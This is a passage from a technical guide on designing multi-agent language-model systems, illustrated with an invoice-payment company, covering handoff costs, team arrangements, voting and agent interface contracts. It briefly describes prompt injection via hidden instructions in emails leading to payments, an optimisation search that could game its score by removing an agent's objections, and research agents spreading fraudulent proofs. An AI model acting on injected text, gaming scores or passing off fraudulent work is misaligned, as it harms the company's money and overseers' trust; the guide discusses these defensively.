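A straight line only approximates how accuracy falls as context grows. If accuracy falls and then levels off, an agent that takes one step may never gain enough from its shorter context to make up for the handoff. An agent that takes several steps can, because it needs only one handoff and benefits on every step. Anchan and Sen give an example in which dividing the work among one-step agents never helps, but dividing it among two-step agents always helps once the task has at least 28 steps. Accuracy may also stay level up to some context length and then drop. In that case, each agent should take as many steps as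 fit before the drop, since handing off earlier gains nothing.

The shape of the curve depends on the model, the task and the definition of failure. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6.0%. But the share of responses without the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%, and most of those responses still contained the right number. A program that reads the answer line would count them all as failures. The instruction to include that line was at the start of the context, far from the question, so repeating it next to the question might solve the problem without dividing the work. Anchan and Sen expect this to work but did not test it.

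### A test on generated ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested the model's predictions, again with gpt-oss-20b. The agents kept a running balance that started at 50,000. Some transactions depended on earlier ones. For example, a release returned money put on hold three to twelve transactions earlier, but it gave only the hold's ID, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note. In the divided system, a fresh agent took over every five transactions, starting from a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions.

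The researchers estimated both taxes without using any results from the divided system. They estimated the attention tax from 17,000 steps by single agents, whose failure rate rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, they ran twelve transactions on separate ledgers and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Steps failed 5.2% of the time in the continued conversation and 2.0% from a note. The failure rate was lower from a note because the context was about 4,600 tokens shorter. After correcting for that difference, they estimated the handoff tax at 0.036.

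From these measurements they predicted that dividing the work would start to give better results at 10 transactions. They also predicted how often each system would succeed at 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They then ran both systems on the same 100 ledgers at each length. A run counted as a success if every transaction changed the balance by the right amount and every note carried the balance forward unchanged. They left out percentage fees because one mistake in the balance makes every later fee wrong.

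| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five-step agents, predicted | Five-step agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Dividing the work did better at all three lengths, and every observed rate was within 9 percentage points of its prediction. It also did better when the researchers checked only whether the final balance was right, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4% and 10% to 0%.

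The test is encouraging, but it covers only one task and one small model with little room for reasoning. No run was shorter than 20 transactions, so nobody observed the crossover, and the estimate of 10 has an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. The 95% interval for the handoff tax is −0.10 to 0.18, which includes zero. The single agent nearly always failed at 50 and 100 transactions, so the winner was easy to predict. The researchers also settled their method of analysis after all the runs were complete.

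They gave both systems the same reasoning allowance per step, but not the same total. At 20 transactions, the divided system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly because of the notes. At 100, the two generated about the same number, but the single agent processed ten times as much input as the divided system because it reread its growing context at every step.

The formula for the best share remains untested because the researchers tried only one share, five transactions per agent, which they had chosen beforehand. With the measured values, the formula gives 4.8.

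### One agent that clears its own context

That test didn't require separate agents. The five-step agents all ran on the same model and did the same job. A single agent that wrote itself a note and cleared its context every five transactions would have the same text in its context at each step, so its predicted success rate is the same. Anchan and Sen argue that in tasks with several independent branches, too, the benefit comes from the fresh context and "the second agent is incidental to it". They cite work by Sun and colleagues in which one agent folds finished parts of a task out of its active context.

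Clearing an agent's context still requires a handoff note, which can omit details, but it avoids most of the coordination layer because there is only one prompt, one set of permissions and one place where decisions are made. For a long task that doesn't need separate permissions, this is the simpler design and the one to try first. The builder can also keep the full record in a file that the agent can search for details missing from the note.

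Under the model, a note is worth lengthening as long as the added text lowers the handoff tax by more than it raises the attention tax, whoever reads the note. In the test, the estimated handoff tax fell from 0.077 to 0.036 and then to 0.015 as the notes grew from 137 to 183 and then to 255 tokens. The last 72 tokens lowered the handoff tax by 0.021 and, at the slope measured for short contexts, raised the attention tax by about 0.003 over five steps. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that the shorter notes were too short.

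### Reasons to divide that have nothing to do with accuracy

The results in favour of one agent compare a team with a single agent that is allowed to see and do everything, but sometimes no agent should have that much access. *PACE* (2026), a study of what extra agents add beyond extra computing, notes that the argument from information holds only if the amount of reasoning is fixed and the agent does not get worse as its context grows. It lists three kinds of task for which the argument may not hold: tasks that need separate contexts, use outside tools in parallel, or run code in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the code from affecting other systems.

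The strongest reason to divide the work in the invoice system is to separate permissions. A single agent would read strangers' emails and control the bank connection, so a hidden instruction in an email could lead straight to a payment. Meyerson and colleagues argue that agents with narrow tasks are easier to confine and audit, though they did not test this. Separation gives the company a point at which to check a request before money moves, but it is not enough by itself, because a combination of individually safe agents can still be unsafe.

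When the information belongs to separate owners, there is even less choice about dividing the work. A supplier will not give the company's agent its price limits and internal emails, and the company will not give the supplier's agent access to its accounts. The ideal decision maker in the theorem of Ao and colleagues would need both sets of information. The two companies therefore have to use two agents and accept some loss when the agents communicate, though they can reduce it by agreeing on what each message must contain.

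Speed is a good reason to divide a task when its parts are independent. Ten agents can process ten unrelated invoices in roughly the time one agent needs for one. When the parts depend on each other, the gain is less certain. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that a single agent can match any team of standard language models with the same total work, up to a constant factor. A team can shorten the longest chain of steps only by communicating more, and in the worst case it communicates a great deal without shortening the chain. These results describe how computation and communication grow as tasks get larger, so they do not rule out a useful gain on a particular office task. But a builder should measure the time saved rather than assume that five agents are five times as fast.

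### Where to put the boundaries

The two taxes give the company no reason to use three agents for a single invoice. Reading an email, finding the order and preparing a payment take only a few steps, and with the ledger's illustrative values even one handoff is not worthwhile before the eighth step. The reason to divide the work is permissions, so the agent that reads strangers' emails should be separate from anything that can change bank details or move money. Splitting the reading further into "extract the amount" and "extract the date" would add a handoff without protecting anything.

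Reconciling a whole month of transactions makes the context long enough for fresh starts to matter. The formula can be used to estimate how often to start afresh, but it applies the same handoff tax to every boundary. Anchan and Sen treat a boundary between independent subtasks as free of handoff tax, since the next agent needs nothing from the last one. With the illustrative values, 20 agents that each reconcile five transactions succeed 16% of the time if each needs a note from the one before, and 27% of the time if the groups of transactions are independent.

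The company should therefore divide the month's transactions by supplier before dividing them by number. Payments to different suppliers rarely depend on each other, while a deposit and the invoice it partly covers belong in the same context. If one supplier has 60 related transactions, the agent can start afresh within that group at points where few items are open, and list the open items in its note. In either case, ordinary software should add up the amounts, because it adds correctly however long the ledger is.

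## Choosing who directs whom and how results are merged

Dividing a month's transactions by supplier determines what each agent works on, but the company must still decide who assigns the groups, who resolves disagreements between agents, and how to merge the results into one set of accounts. The right choice depends heavily on the task. In one comparison, an orchestrator with workers raised the success rate from 35% to 63% on financial questions but halved it in a planning game.

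### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

That comparison comes from Kim and colleagues. The 2026 version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and an arrangement. The arrangements are the five described earlier, with the pipeline replaced by a hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers can also message one another. The researchers gave every arrangement the same tools and task prompts, and each team had three working agents. The nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

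The table gives average success across the models. Figures marked "about" follow from a reported percentage change.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | about 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
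| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (orchestrator) |
| Crafting in a game | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

In relative terms, the results range from a gain of 80.8% for the orchestrator in finance to a loss of 70.0% for independent agents in crafting. The average over all tasks and teams is a loss of 0.3%, which is a poor guide to any particular combination of task and team. The software and command-line rows use only 20 tasks each, so a single model's score there could be off by about 20 percentage points, and small differences in those rows mean little.

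### Why finance gained and crafting lost

The crafting tasks are based on the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. An orchestrator split the same job among three workers. One researched the recipe, which takes a single instant lookup. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third did anything necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages about a job that had no useful way to be divided.

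A question about a merger involved more work that could be divided among agents. A single agent searched the news, then the companies' official filings, and continued one search at a time, but it didn't cover enough. With an orchestrator, one worker researched news and regulation, another researched the filings, and a third assessed the effects on the companies' operations. The workers didn't have to wait for one another, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

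The invoice system contains both kinds of job. When a supplier disputes a payment, one agent can search the emails while others search the accounts and delivery notes, so an orchestrator may help. Matching one invoice to one order is more like making the wall.

Part of the gain in finance may come from extra searching, because the teams worked longer. Kim and colleagues report that they matched reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per attempt. But single agents took 7.2 turns on average, while teams under an orchestrator took 27.7. Single agents also had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as those teams, at almost the same average success rate, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. A single agent with a larger allowance might have closed some of the gap.

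Independent agents took 58% more turns than a single agent, peers took 263% more, an orchestrator's team 285% more and the hybrid 515% more. The study calls these percentages message overhead, but they match the turn counts, and the independent agents exchanged no messages. The hybrid's extra links also created more opportunities for coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These failures occurred at a rate of 12.4% in the hybrid, 3.2% among peers and 1.8% under a plain orchestrator.

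### Can a formula pick the arrangement?

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, a single agent's success rate and measurements such as extra turns. It correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for predictions from the model's ability alone and 20% for guessing.

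The 87% applies only to familiar tasks, because the researchers had already fitted the equation to other results from the same benchmarks as the held-back configurations. They also tested the equation on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3. It predicted that the hybrid would do best with all three, but each time an orchestrator or a group of peers beat the hybrid by 6 to 9 percentage points.

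A simpler rule from the same study is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. A rule like this makes sense because a team has less to improve when one agent already does well, while coordination adds the same overhead. The rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers checked. But peers did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

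The statistical support for the rule is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The relevant term in their equation measures whether adding agents helps less when the single agent is stronger. Its p-value is 0.004 in the ordinary analysis, but it rises to 0.105, which is not significant by the usual standard, when the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related. The term they cite as remaining significant in that stricter analysis is a different one, which shows only that success is higher on tasks where single agents do well. A builder can use 45% as a reason to test a single agent first, but not as a cut-off.

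### Seventeen times more errors?

The study's error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator, are estimates, based on the tokens in traces, of how much extra work coordination failures create. They don't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the rise in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

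Their own average success rates suggest that the rise is even smaller. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time and independent agents 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. Agents with an orchestrator failed about as often as single agents (a ratio of 1.01), and peers failed slightly less often. The results vary widely between tasks, and in crafting, independent agents failed almost twice as often as single agents.

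It is also unclear what the 17.2 measures. The researchers counted no coordination failures among the independent agents, because these agents did not coordinate. When the researchers put the amplification factor into their equation with the other measurements, it had no significant effect of its own.

The independent agents were also at a disadvantage because the last step joined their three outputs without comparing them or counting votes. Kim and colleagues designed it this way to separate the effect of working in parallel from the effect of correcting errors. The poor results for independent agents are therefore not evidence against independent agents whose answers go to a vote.

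### Voting and shared mistakes

Suppose the company runs several copies of the reader agent on every invoice, and ordinary software accepts the amount that most of them report. This works well if the copies make different mistakes. But copies of one model have the same training and read the same email, so they tend to fail on the same invoices.

Let p be the probability that one copy is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two copies. The probability that both are wrong is

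p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two copies of an agent each have an error rate of 5.5% and their errors have a correlation of 0.12, both will err on the same case 0.93% of the time. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 0.30%, so even this weak correlation roughly triples the number of errors that get past a second copy. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives limits on error that allow for such correlation, for designs in which an action needs a second approval.

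Adding more copies helps only up to a point. Assume that the correlation comes from a *common shock*, meaning that some invoices make every copy fail in the same way. For example, every copy might read "480,00 euros" as 48,000 euros. Let c be the share of such invoices. On all other invoices, each copy fails independently with probability q. Then

p = c + (1 − c)q and ρ = c(1 − p) / ((1 − c)p).

Solving the second equation for c gives

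c = ρp / (1 − p + ρp) = 0.0066 / 0.9516 ≈ 0.0069.

On about 0.7% of invoices, every copy reports the wrong amount, so the majority is wrong however many copies there are. The table compares this with independent errors, assuming that wrong copies all report the same amount.

| Copies voting | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.87% | 1.4% |
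| 5 | 0.15% | 0.80% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 0.71% |
| Very many | 0% | 0.69% |

Three copies remove most of the errors, and five remove nearly all that voting can remove. A company that processes 10,000 invoices would still pay about 69 wrong amounts, and voting would not flag them because the copies agree on those invoices. In the million-move puzzle described earlier, this rate of shared mistakes would have ended the run after about 150 moves on average, so such mistakes must have been far rarer there.

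The floor depends on why the errors are correlated, which can't be determined from ρ alone. Invoices might instead vary gradually in difficulty, with few that most of the copies get wrong. If the error rate follows a beta distribution across invoices, with the same average and correlation, the floor is only about 0.2%. The company can measure the floor by running many copies on a sample of invoices with known amounts and counting how often most of the copies are wrong.

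Using different models should reduce shared mistakes, but there is little evidence that it makes teams better. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams in web research. The seven with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than a team made entirely of the stronger model, while the six groups of peers scored 2 points higher. Only one of the 13 combined models from different makers, and it scored 20 points lower. These teams divided or debated the work, so the experiment did not test a simple vote between different models. If a company can afford the stronger model in only one role, the results suggest using it for the workers. Strong workers under a weak orchestrator scored 2 to 5 points higher than weak workers under a strong one, with models from each of the three makers.

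As with a single agent's misreading, a check against the purchasing department's order is a better remedy, so the order should outrank the vote.

### By hand, by search or by the agents themselves

The designer of an arrangement can contribute knowledge of how the work is done. Orogat and colleagues tested kinds of instruction by having GPT-4o mini write programs that make predictions from data. Telling the model it was a "data scientist" or an "engineer" made almost no difference. Step-by-step instructions based on expert practice raised the F1 score, a measure of how well a program sorts cases into classes, from about 42 to 96 or more on one data set and from about 65 to 95 on another. On a third, the gain was at most about 5 points. Several scores on the first data set were a perfect 100, which is surprising for a task like predicting star ratings, so the largest gain may be inflated.

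Access to information helped only where missing information was the obstacle. A tool that described the data raised the best score on one data set from 37 to 79, but it barely changed the results on the two where expert steps had helped most. These tests involved single agents, but the lesson also applies to assigning roles in a team, where naming the ledger agent "senior accountant" doesn't give it a procedure for checking an invoice against an order.

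A program can also search for a good arrangement by trying many and keeping those that score well. Kim and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which an automatic search chose an arrangement for each question and got at least comparable results for 6% to 45% of the cost. This makes sense when a quick and trustworthy score exists, as with questions that have known answers. It is riskier in the invoice system. If the score were the share of invoices paid without human help, the search could raise it by removing the ledger agent's objections. The company should therefore fix permissions and approvals first and let the search vary only the rest.

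*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested leaving the choice to the agents, which seems the most flexible approach. It used 11 models from seven makers, and the model working on a task could pass any part of it to one of the other ten. Across 23,375 attempts at tasks, the study varied the information each model received about the others, from names alone to descriptions of their strengths.

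The models were poor at choosing which model to ask. Given only names, they picked the model with the best record for the relevant skill 14.2% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. When the prompt already contained descriptions, the figure was between 7.5% and 20.8%, depending on how the researchers had written them. It rose to 29.5% when the models had to look the descriptions up. Some also favoured models from their own maker. GPT-5.5 chose them at 3.65 times the rate expected by chance, though over only 52 delegations.

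Average success was about the same whatever the models knew, so better choices did not lead to better results. One reason is that the models seldom delegated. When given only names, they delegated 0.41 times per task in general research and 0.02 times in customer-service conversations.

Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would raise success by 15 to 31 percentage points. This is an optimistic upper limit because it assumes that the model with the best earlier record takes over the entire task and does as well as before. Some of those records cover a few dozen tasks or fewer, and the best of several uncertain records is usually partly luck. Much of the estimated gain also comes from replacing a weak model with a strong one, and a company could get that part by starting with the strong model.

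Dochkina's results were more favourable to self-organisation, but the best came from agents that chose their roles within a fixed order. The fraudulent proofs that spread among DeepMind's research agents show the danger of accepting work automatically. The evidence so far supports letting agents decide how to do their part, while a person decides who can accept a result and what evidence they need to accept it.

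### The objection that stronger models will make arrangement irrelevant

If models keep improving, work on how to arrange agents may be wasted, because a model that rarely makes mistakes hardly needs a reviewer and one that can handle a whole task hardly needs helpers. There is some evidence for this. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Mingyan Gao and others in which teams lost much of their advantage as models improved. The ethics gap that Shen and colleagues found between teams and single agents also nearly disappeared in consulting tasks with a newer model.

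*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, July 2026) found something close to the opposite at the lower end of the range. The study tested four systems on 89 command-line tasks. The smallest was a single agent. The three-agent version had a solver, a tester who could send work back, and a summariser. The five-agent version added an explorer, who inspected the computer first, and an approver. The largest also separated planning from solving and added an agent to refine the result. Each agent passed on a written summary and chose the next agent from at most three options.

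| Agents | Success with GPT-5 mini | Extra output tokens | Share of solved tasks that every run solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | none | 42% |
| 3 | 34.1% | +100% | 46% |
| 5 | 34.8% | +140% | 36% |
| 7 | 31.5% | +320% | 46% |

With GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, success stayed between 9% and 10.5% however the agents were arranged, so only the stronger model benefited from a team in this comparison. A tester helps little if it can't recognise mistakes or the solver can't correct them.

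The best result came at an intermediate number of agents, but this peak is not very informative. Three and five agents did almost equally well. With seven, the time limit cut off 50 tasks per run, compared with about three for a single agent, so much of the decline came from slowness and not necessarily from worse work. The extra layer of authority had little effect, since the approver sent work back in only 19 of 257 runs with GPT-5 mini.

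Reliability is the more serious problem for a payment system. Of the tasks each version solved at least once, it failed more than half in at least one other run, and adding agents did not change that. The five-agent figure is not quite comparable because that version ran five times, which makes it harder to solve a task in every run. Sander and colleagues suspect testers and approvers adopt the solver's understanding of the task and then confirm it. They recommend telling reviewers to look for faults but did not test this.

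The study doesn't show whether the five-agent version helps the strongest models. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 71.5% of the tasks, but the researchers ran it only in that version, so there is no single-agent result to compare. The 71.5% score was in the middle of the public ranking for systems using the same model, which suggests that this five-agent team had no special advantage.

Results from other tests with newer models are mixed. In the web research tasks that Kim and colleagues used to check their equation, the best team beat a single agent by 48% to 45% with GPT-5.2, by 50% to 36% with Gemini 3 Pro and by 48% to 34% with Gemini 3 Flash. The models had identical scores on a general index of ability but gained very different amounts, so a model's overall strength is a poor guide to whether it benefits from a team. In *PublicAgent*, Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) report that specialised agents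 for finding and analysing public data helped even the strongest of five models, with a "win rate" of 97.5%. Leaving out the agent that found or analysed the data caused outright failures, though this may show only that those jobs have to be done.

Making a model plan before it answers can cause format errors and slow it down, and Orogat and colleagues found that better models fix only the first problem. They tested a toolkit feature that requires the plan to follow a strict format. Qwen-7B, a small model, broke the format on 84.7% of one set of mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 13.0% to 3.4%. Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 never broke it, but planning did not improve their answers, and it multiplied the running time by 2.5 to 4 for GPT-5.6 and by 9 to 15 for Opus 5. The questions were short and these models already answered about nine in ten correctly, so planning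 may still help on longer work.

The objection is therefore partly right. On tasks that a strong model already does well, a team is increasingly likely to add costs without improving accuracy, and a company should retest its arrangement whenever it changes models. But a stronger ledger agent still can't consult a delivery note that nobody gave it, and the company still has to decide whether that agent's objection stops a payment. A company's decision to prevent any one agent from both changing bank details and releasing money also doesn't depend on how capable the agents are.

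### Matching the arrangement to the task

The links between agents should depend on which agents need which information. Orogat and colleagues gave groups of up to 100 agents several coordination problems in which each agent could message only the agents it was linked to. When all the agents had to settle on the same value, only groups in which every agent could message every other succeeded consistently. These groups took three rounds at every size. With 100 agents, they used about 2.6 million tokens, while one sparsely linked group used 10.7 million and failed.

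Full connection worked poorly when agents had to pair off. With 50 agents, it scored 24%, compared with 80% for a hierarchy, though the fully connected group had only three rounds and the hierarchy had 13. Sparse links worked well when agents only had to avoid clashing with their neighbours.

A company can use different arrangements for different jobs. The invoice system might use a pipeline for routine payments, a vote among copies of the reader agent for extracting amounts, and an orchestrator for disputes. The table suggests an arrangement to try first for each kind of task and compare with a single agent that has the same budget.

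| Feature of the task | Arrangement to try first | Who decides and how results are merged |
|---|---|---|
| Each step needs the result of the one before | One agent, with a fresh context at intervals if the task is long | The agent, within fixed permissions |
| A single agent already succeeds most of the time | One agent and an outside check | The check can block the result |
| Several sources can be searched separately | Orchestrator with workers | The orchestrator combines the findings and keeps a link to each source |
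| The search is wide and nobody knows where the answer lies | Peers who search separately, then compare findings | A rule fixed in advance, such as a vote after a set number of rounds |
| Answers are short and software can compare them | Three to five independent copies | A majority vote, with split votes going to a person |
| Copies tend to make the same mistake | A program or agent with different evidence | The evidence outranks the vote |
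| All agents must end up with the same value | Every agent linked to every other | Agreement within a fixed number of rounds |
| Agents only need to avoid clashing with a few others | Sparse links | Each agent settles matters with its neighbours |
| Experts already know the right steps | A pipeline with a written procedure | Each stage can reject what it receives |
| One part needs access that another must not have | Separate agents, even if accuracy falls slightly | A fixed rule or a person approves the risky step |

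## Specifying what one agent passes to another

Keeping the ledger agent away from the bank connection protects the company's money only if the company also controls what the ledger agent passes to the payment agent. Programming toolkits offer several ways to connect two agents, each with its own defaults for what the receiving agent sees and which agent is responsible for the task afterwards. Connecting the agents doesn't ensure that a message contains what the receiver needs, so the company also has to write down what every message must contain.

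### Four ways to connect two agents

One agent can call another as a tool, transfer the conversation to it, write to a store that both can read, or leave a message in a queue.

| Interface | What the receiver sees | Who keeps control | What is easily lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as a tool | The request that the caller writes | The caller, which gets the result back | Anything the caller leaves out of the request |
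| Transferred conversation | The earlier messages, minus whatever the toolkit or a filter removes | The receiver | Tool results; a clear statement of the task |
| Shared state | The entries it reads | Whatever decides which agent runs next | Who wrote an entry, when, and on what evidence |
| Message queue | One message at a time | Each agent controls its own work | The order of messages; whether anyone has acted on them |

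Tool calls and handoffs differ mainly in who is responsible for the task afterwards. An agent that calls another as a tool stays responsible. After a handoff in Microsoft's Agent Framework, the receiving agent owns the task, and no central agent manages the work. If the ledger agent hands off an invoice and the bank then rejects the payment, the ledger agent may never find out, and the accounts may still list the invoice as paid.

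OpenAI's, Google's and Amazon's toolkits also let agents transfer work to each other. Microsoft's *A Tour of the Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) recommends transfers when a specialist may need to ask a follow-up question or may find that the request belongs elsewhere, which a fixed pipeline can't handle. Disputed invoices fit that description, unlike routine ones.

A transferred conversation can contain less than a developer expects. OpenAI's toolkit passes on the whole conversation unless the developer adds a filter, and one of its ready-made filters removes all tool calls. *Multi Agent*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, also describes a filter for what an agent returns, which adds only the agent's last message to the shared conversation. Microsoft's framework sends each agent's replies to all the others but leaves out the contents of tool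 calls. Yet Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* states that every agent "always has the full conversation history". If the ledger agent looks up an order for 4,300 euros and writes "the amount matches", the payment agent receives that sentence but not the order.

The receiver can also see too much. By default, any agent in a Microsoft handoff workflow can pass the conversation to any other. A developer can restrict this, for example by letting only the returns agent pass customers to the refunds agent. But these rules control only which agent takes over next, and every agent still receives every message. If a company blocked handoffs from the reader agent to the payment agent, the payment agent would still receive the reader agent's messages, including any hostile text copied from an email.

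In the same framework, an agent that replies without handing off normally waits for a person. In an experimental autonomous mode, it instead receives an automatic message saying that the user did not respond and that it should carry on. If the ledger agent had asked whether to pay the full or the reduced amount, this message would leave the choice to the ledger agent. For payments, it is better to set the bank tool to always require a person's approval. The workflow can save its state and wait days for the person's answer.

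With shared state, nobody has to guess in advance what the next agent will need. Google's toolkit provides a shared store, and LangGraph, another widely used toolkit, builds a system as a graph of steps that read and update a common state. However, an entry can remain in the store after the facts behind it have changed. If the ledger agent writes "approved" and the supplier then sends a corrected invoice, the new amount may end up next to the old approval. Storing the invoice's version number with the approval lets ordinary software detect the mismatch.

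A queue holds messages until the receiver is ready, so the ledger agent can keep working while the payment agent is busy or offline. Many queues deliver a message again if the receiver does not confirm it in time. If the payment agent crashes after paying an invoice but before confirming the message, it will receive the invoice again and may pay it twice. The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the bank connection reject a second transfer with the same number.

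### A contract for the payment handoff

Suppose the order in the earlier short-delivery example was for 4,800 euros and the purchasing department agreed to pay 4,300. The table gives an interface contract for the handoff from the ledger agent to the payment agent, along with the terms for this invoice.

| Part | What the contract requires | This invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One payment for one invoice, with a unique payment number | Pay invoice 2031; payment number 7716 |
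| Inputs and their sources | Every value with a link to the record it came from; the bank account only from the supplier list | 4,300 euros including tax (order 884, warehouse note 52, purchasing department's approval of the reduction); account from supplier entry 57 |
| Permitted actions | Read the linked records; make one transfer up to the stated amount; change no records | One transfer of at most 4,300 euros |
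| Output format | Separate fields for status (paid, refused or unknown), amount, currency, time and bank reference | The payment agent fills in the fields |
| Evidence of completion | The bank's own confirmation | A bank reference for payment 7716 |
| Open doubts | Every unresolved question, marked as blocking or not; "none" if the ledger agent looked and found none | Not blocking: the supplier has not yet sent a credit note for 500 euros |
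| Deadline | A date and time after which the payment agent needs a new message before it can pay | 14 March, 17:00 |
| On failure | Make no second transfer; look up the payment number at the bank; report to a named employee | Report to the head of accounts |

The earlier message "query resolved, approved" would fail this contract because it has no amount, sources or list of doubts. The ledger agent has to write "none" in that list when it finds no problems, because a blank field could also mean that it never looked. The status "unknown" is for when the bank connection breaks during a transfer, since the agent would otherwise have to guess between "paid" and "refused".

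Microsoft's *Design agent handoff message schemas* puts such terms in the agents' instructions instead of using a separate program to validate messages. This is quick to set up, but the model can still ignore an instruction, whereas a program between the agents can reject any message with a missing field. OpenAI's toolkit offers part of this check, since a developer can require the model to supply data in a fixed format with a handoff, such as the reason for an escalation. By default, though, the receiving agent also sees the earlier conversation, so it might act on an "approved" from ten messages ago even though the contract lists a doubt that should block the work. The company should filter out the conversation and pass only the contract's fields and links.

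The line on permitted actions informs the payment agent of its limit, but the bank connection should enforce that limit by refusing any larger transfer, whatever the message contains. The contract also makes every message longer, but Anchan and Sen's test suggests that longer notes can be worthwhile if they lower the handoff tax.

### How one agent's guarantee supports the next

Engineers use contracts like this to reason about a system one part at a time, a method called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each agent has an assumption A about what it receives and a guarantee G about what it delivers. It meets its contract if G holds whenever A does. A chain of agents fits together if each guarantee establishes the next assumption:

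G(i) ⇒ A(i+1).

Every guarantee in the chain holds if the first assumption holds and every agent meets its contract, so nobody has to analyse all the agents' behaviour at once.

Two agents can each meet their own contract and still be incompatible. Suppose the reader agent guarantees "the total printed on the invoice", while the ledger agent assumes "the total including tax". If an invoice prints the total before tax, the reader agent meets its guarantee, but the ledger agent's assumption is false. Testing each agent against its own contract would not reveal the problem, but comparing the guarantee with the assumption would, even before either agent runs.

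If an agent's assumption fails, its contract no longer requires anything of it, so anything it does next counts as correct. The receiver should therefore check its assumptions where it can and refuse the work if one fails. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suggests a gentler rule, under which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. The paper acknowledges that this requires a way to measure how much two meanings differ, and that no suitable measure exists for language models.

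Contracts need extra care when agents pass data in a loop. Suppose the reader agent guarantees a genuine order number as long as the ledger agent sends it one, and the ledger agent guarantees the same in return. The two agents could then pass an invented number back and forth without either breaking its contract. To prevent this, at least one of them has to look the number up in the purchasing department's list without relying on the other.

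Some checks also have to wait for information, so a single check at the start isn't enough. In an example from Bensalem and colleagues, software can compare a care robot's plan with its instructions before the robot sets off, check conditions in the building once sensor readings are available, and check for collisions only while the robot moves. Similarly, the company can check that a payment is of a permitted kind before it opens the accounts. It has to find the order before it can compare the amounts, and it can't be sure that nobody has already paid until the moment of transfer.

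Their architecture covers the stages of a single agent's work. They leave open how to extend it to several agents, but expect this to need another layer that traces each instruction back to a person who had the authority to give it.

### Five interfaces that each hold 98% of the time

A language model meets its contract only most of the time, so the company needs to know how failures add up. Let p(i) be the probability that interface i holds. The probability that at least one interface fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate failure probabilities, which gives

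P(all n hold) ≥ p(1) + … + p(n) − (n − 1).

Bensalem and colleagues state this bound for three layers. For five interfaces that each hold 98% of the time, the bound is 5 × 0.98 − 4 = 0.90, so all five hold at once at least 90% of the time, however their failures depend on one another.

The true figure is exactly 90% if no two interfaces fail on the same invoice, and 98% if they always fail together. If the failures are independent, it is 0.98^5, or 90.4%, so the company gains almost nothing by assuming independence. The guarantee weakens quickly in longer chains. With twenty such interfaces, all twenty hold at least 60% of the time, and with fifty the formula guarantees nothing.

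The accuracy of these figures depends on the measured success rates. If an interface holds in 98 of 100 test runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 93% to nearly 100%. At 93% each, the guarantee for five interfaces drops to 65%. The company also has to measure the success rates again whenever it changes a model, because they change even though the contract doesn't.

A better measurement is how often each interface holds when all the earlier ones have held. Multiplying those rates gives the exact probability that the whole chain holds. For example, if the first interface holds 98% of the time and each of the other four then holds 99.5% of the time, the chain holds 0.98 × 0.995^4 ≈ 96% of the time.

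Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter lower bound that adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together, but it is wrong. If three layers always fail on the same 2% of runs, it gives 100% when the true figure is 98%. Adding these probabilities only for pairs of neighbouring layers gives a valid bound.

### What software can check before the agents run

A *type* states what kind of value a program accepts or returns, such as a number or a date. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) applies types to agents. If one agent turns values of type A into type B, and the next turns B into C, the rules allow the combination and give it the type A → C. This applies assume-guarantee reasoning to formats. Computer-checked proofs show that a correctly typed system either returns a value of the promised type or stops at a failed check. They also show that a loop limited to n rounds ends within n rounds, provided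 each call to a model or tool ends.

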